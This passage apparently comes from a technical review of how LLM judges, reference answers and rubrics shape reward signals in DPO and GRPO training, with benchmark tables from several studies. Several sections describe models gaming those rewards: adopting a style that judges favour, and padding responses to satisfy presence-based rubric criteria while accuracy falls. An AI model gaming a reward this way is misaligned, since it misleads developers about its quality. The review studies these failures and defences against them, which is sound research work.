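DPO trains the model to favour the better response without a separate reward model. For a better response w and a worse response l, it minimises

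loss = −log σ(β · [log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l)])

where p is the probability the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that starting point. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when w becomes more likely, relative to where it started, than l.

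The team scored the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
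| Then DPO, ArmoRM as judge | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge references added an average of 5.3 points for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen, but most of the improvement came from other parts of the training. Llama gained 48.1 points on AlpacaEval: 28.9 from fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers, 13.6 from DPO with a reference-free judge, and 5.6 from adding references to the judge's prompt. On Arena-Hard, references added only 2.3 points for Qwen, about the margin of error on each score.

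ArmoRM, an 8B reward model trained on preferences, did about as well without any references. These results suggest that developers without preference data can use references instead, but that a good reward model doesn't need them.

The references also make this less of a self-improvement method than it may seem. The model in training acts as the judge, but it judges against references from DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The method therefore transfers ability from a stronger model, and is less useful to a developer whose own model is already the strongest available.

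Both benchmarks also use GPT models as judges to compare each response with one from GPT-4, so a model could score higher by adopting a style that those judges rate highly. A model might learn that style from DeepSeek's references, both in fine-tuning and through the judge that uses them in training. Human evaluation of the trained models would help rule this out, but Shi and colleagues report none.

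A second run, with weaker references from GPT-4o mini, is hard to interpret because the results differ so much between benchmarks. Adding references to the judge's prompt raised the score by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Compared with the run that used DeepSeek's references, the final score was 28.7 points lower on AlpacaEval but almost as high on Arena-Hard (58.3 against 58.7). Repeating both runs would show whether this pattern holds.

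The gain was large on coding and maths for both models, but smaller on creative tasks for Qwen, so the benefit may come largely from prompts with right answers. Responses were collected only once, before DPO began, so the model couldn't find new ways to get high scores from the judge during training. The experiment shows that references can make one round of training more effective, but it doesn't test whether they prevent reward hacking over a long run.

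### Turning a reference into a rubric

A developer can also use a reference answer once, to write a rubric for the question, without showing the reference to the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model read each question with its reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours to correct severe acidosis. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too quickly is risky. The resulting rubric includes these criteria:

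- the response applies the correct formula (Essential);
- it recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (Essential);
- it explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (Important).

A judge with this rubric can check the dose without the reference and accept responses that differ in wording or order. But if the reference gave the wrong dose, the judge would reward the same mistake, and if another dose were also acceptable, the judge would reject it.

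The simplest way to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward is a weighted average:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues set the weight at 1.0 for Essential criteria and 0.7 for Important ones. If a response to the bicarbonate question met the first and third criteria above but gave the wrong dose, it would earn (1.0 + 0.7)/(1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7) = 0.63. That seems generous for a dosing error, so a model could earn a good reward without getting the most important point right.

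The team got better results overall when the judge read all the criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10. They used this method to compare rubrics from different sources. In each condition they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then tested it on another 1,000:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
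| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric written without a reference worked about as well as giving it a reference answer. A difference of 0.3 points is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference-based judge. The rubric written from a reference did better than both, and slightly better than the human-written rubric.

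The benefit of using a reference to write the rubric is less certain than the table suggests. The 32.0% comes from rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote without references, but GPT-4o's rubrics, also written without references, reached 34.2%. Another experiment, apparently using the same configuration as the 35.9% run, scored 37.2%. If repeated runs can differ by more than a point, the 1.7-point gap between the best rubrics with and without references isn't strong evidence that references help.

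Rubrics written without references did much better here than in RubricBench, where judges scored more than 20 points lower with their own rubrics than with human-written ones. But RubricBench selects pairs that mislead judges, while here the rubrics had to guide training on ordinary health questions. Even rubrics from the small Qwen-7B-Instruct reached 31.9%, so a rubric may not have to be very good to work better than scoring without one.

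The test also favours rubrics. HealthBench scores responses with them, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so it could make the same mistakes twice. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same model wrongly gave credit more and more often. Gunjal and colleagues did find that rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where scores are much harder to inflate, by up to 7% in relative terms over direct scoring. But the advantage over a reference-based judge was small there too.

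### When a correct judge rewards a worse answer

A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of frontier models compare a model's responses from before and after medical training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it was not.

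On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses improved by 1.07 points in completeness but fell by 2.91 points in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance and 0.85 in factual correctness.

This is partly because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong. In the note example, a model could satisfy "acknowledges that dogs bark" and "offers to help" by adding three paragraphs that the neighbour would not want to read.

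The rubric-free verdicts also come from models, which may have their own biases, perhaps against long answers. Still, the training responses did contain more incorrect claims as they grew longer. HealthBench didn't reveal the problem, because the model's score there was still rising at the end of training. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of content. Higher HealthBench scores, including those Gunjal and colleagues report, therefore don't show that responses are better overall.

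A reference answer might help here, since a judge could use it to detect claims that the rubric doesn't cover, though only those the reference addresses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a defence that takes less work, in which the program drops a random part of the rubric each time it scores a prompt. All the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, but the same template won't reliably earn full marks. This may make a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

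### One rubric from a hundred expert grades

For a narrow task, experts may be able to write one rubric that covers every prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, studies query rewriting, in which a model rephrases a question so that a search system finds better documents.

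Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. The team checks this rubric against expert grades before training. A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combines these scores with a measure of how well the search worked.

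Their main argument is that a reward has to distinguish between responses. They train with GRPO, a common method in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If every response gets the same reward, there is nothing to learn from. With a yes-or-no reward, a group of 8 and a 10% chance of success each time, this happens with probability 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

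The combined reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the yes-or-no reward. The combined reward also improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. Prometheus would have the same problem as the yes-or-no reward, because it scores in whole numbers and could easily give every response in a group a 4. More variation isn't always better, because a judge that scored at random would also produce plenty of it.

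The study is weak evidence about prompts without answer keys. The team says its method needs no correct answer for each query, but the search half of the reward counts passages that contain a known answer. The training questions and these answers come from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset. In a field without known answers, a developer would have to rely on the expert rubric alone and might benefit less.

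### Feedback that makes the response worse

A judge can also do harm outside training, when a model revises its work on the judge's advice. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints that a program can check, such as length limits. A judge reported faults in each response, the model that wrote it made revisions, and the program checked the constraints again.

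| Feedback | Constraints passed |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that saw the instruction | 88% |
| A perfect list of failed constraints | 90% |

Feedback from the judge that saw only the response made revisions worse than no feedback did. With that feedback, the model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while with only an instruction to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported over half of the 331 as violated. In a smaller test, the share of constraints passed fell over three rounds from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

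Few real judges would lack the instruction, so the team ran a more realistic version in which the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 8 points. The harm also appeared with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The experiment tested revision without changing the model's weights, so the model couldn't learn to exploit the judge. The damage came mostly from false complaints rather than false acceptances. The experiment is still relevant to reward models because the judge's problem was that it hadn't seen the requirements, not that it lacked a reference answer. A developer who trains a model to follow a system prompt should at least show that prompt to the judge, which takes almost no extra work.

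On other tasks, much of the harm came from revision itself. On grade-school maths problems, an instruction to revise without feedback lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%, while feedback from a judge that wasn't given the problem lowered it only to 85%.

### Comparing the options

None of these training runs used Prometheus as the judge, so the comparison below rests mostly on general models.

| What guides the judge | Cost | Outside information | Known failures |
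|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt | Judging only | None | Accepts plausible wrong answers, which training can multiply |
| Preference training, as in ArmoRM | A large set of compared responses | Preferences of people or other models | Can reward length and formatting |
| Reference from a stronger model | Under a tenth of a cent each for Shi and colleagues | The stronger model's knowledge | Repeats that model's mistakes, may penalise good alternatives, and helps strong judges little |
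| Reference checked by an expert | Up to an hour each for difficult questions | Expert knowledge | Too slow for large training sets, and still only one answer |
| Rubric written from a reference | The reference plus one model call per prompt | The facts that the rubric retains | Rewards what it lists and misses other errors |
| Rubric written without a reference | One model call per prompt | Only what the writing model knows | Can mistake what the prompt requires |
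| One expert rubric for a task | About 100 expert grades for Bansal and colleagues | Expert standards, but no facts about each prompt | Suits only narrow tasks |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 reference answers for $40. The experts in *No Free Labels* needed an hour for each finance question, and at that rate one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to write as many. Experts can therefore check a sample or write a shared rubric, but they can't supply a reference for every prompt in a large training set.

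For a small open judge, a rubric written from a stronger model's reference looks like the best starting point. It takes few resources to produce, gives the judge some of the facts it lacks, and is less likely than the reference to make the judge penalise different wording. For factual prompts, it may be worth also keeping the reference in the judge's prompt, with instructions to use it only for checking claims. Nobody in these studies trained a model with both, so that last suggestion is a guess.

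Many training sets mix open-ended prompts with ones that have a definite answer, and developers can treat the two kinds differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which combining answer checking for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either method alone.

Whichever option a developer chooses, the training judge's scores can't show when it has started to reward bad answers. A second judge has to score some of the responses during training, preferably a stronger one that doesn't use the rubric. In the medical runs, scores from a panel with the rubric exposed the weak judge's mistakes, but only scores from the panel without the rubric showed that the answers were getting worse.
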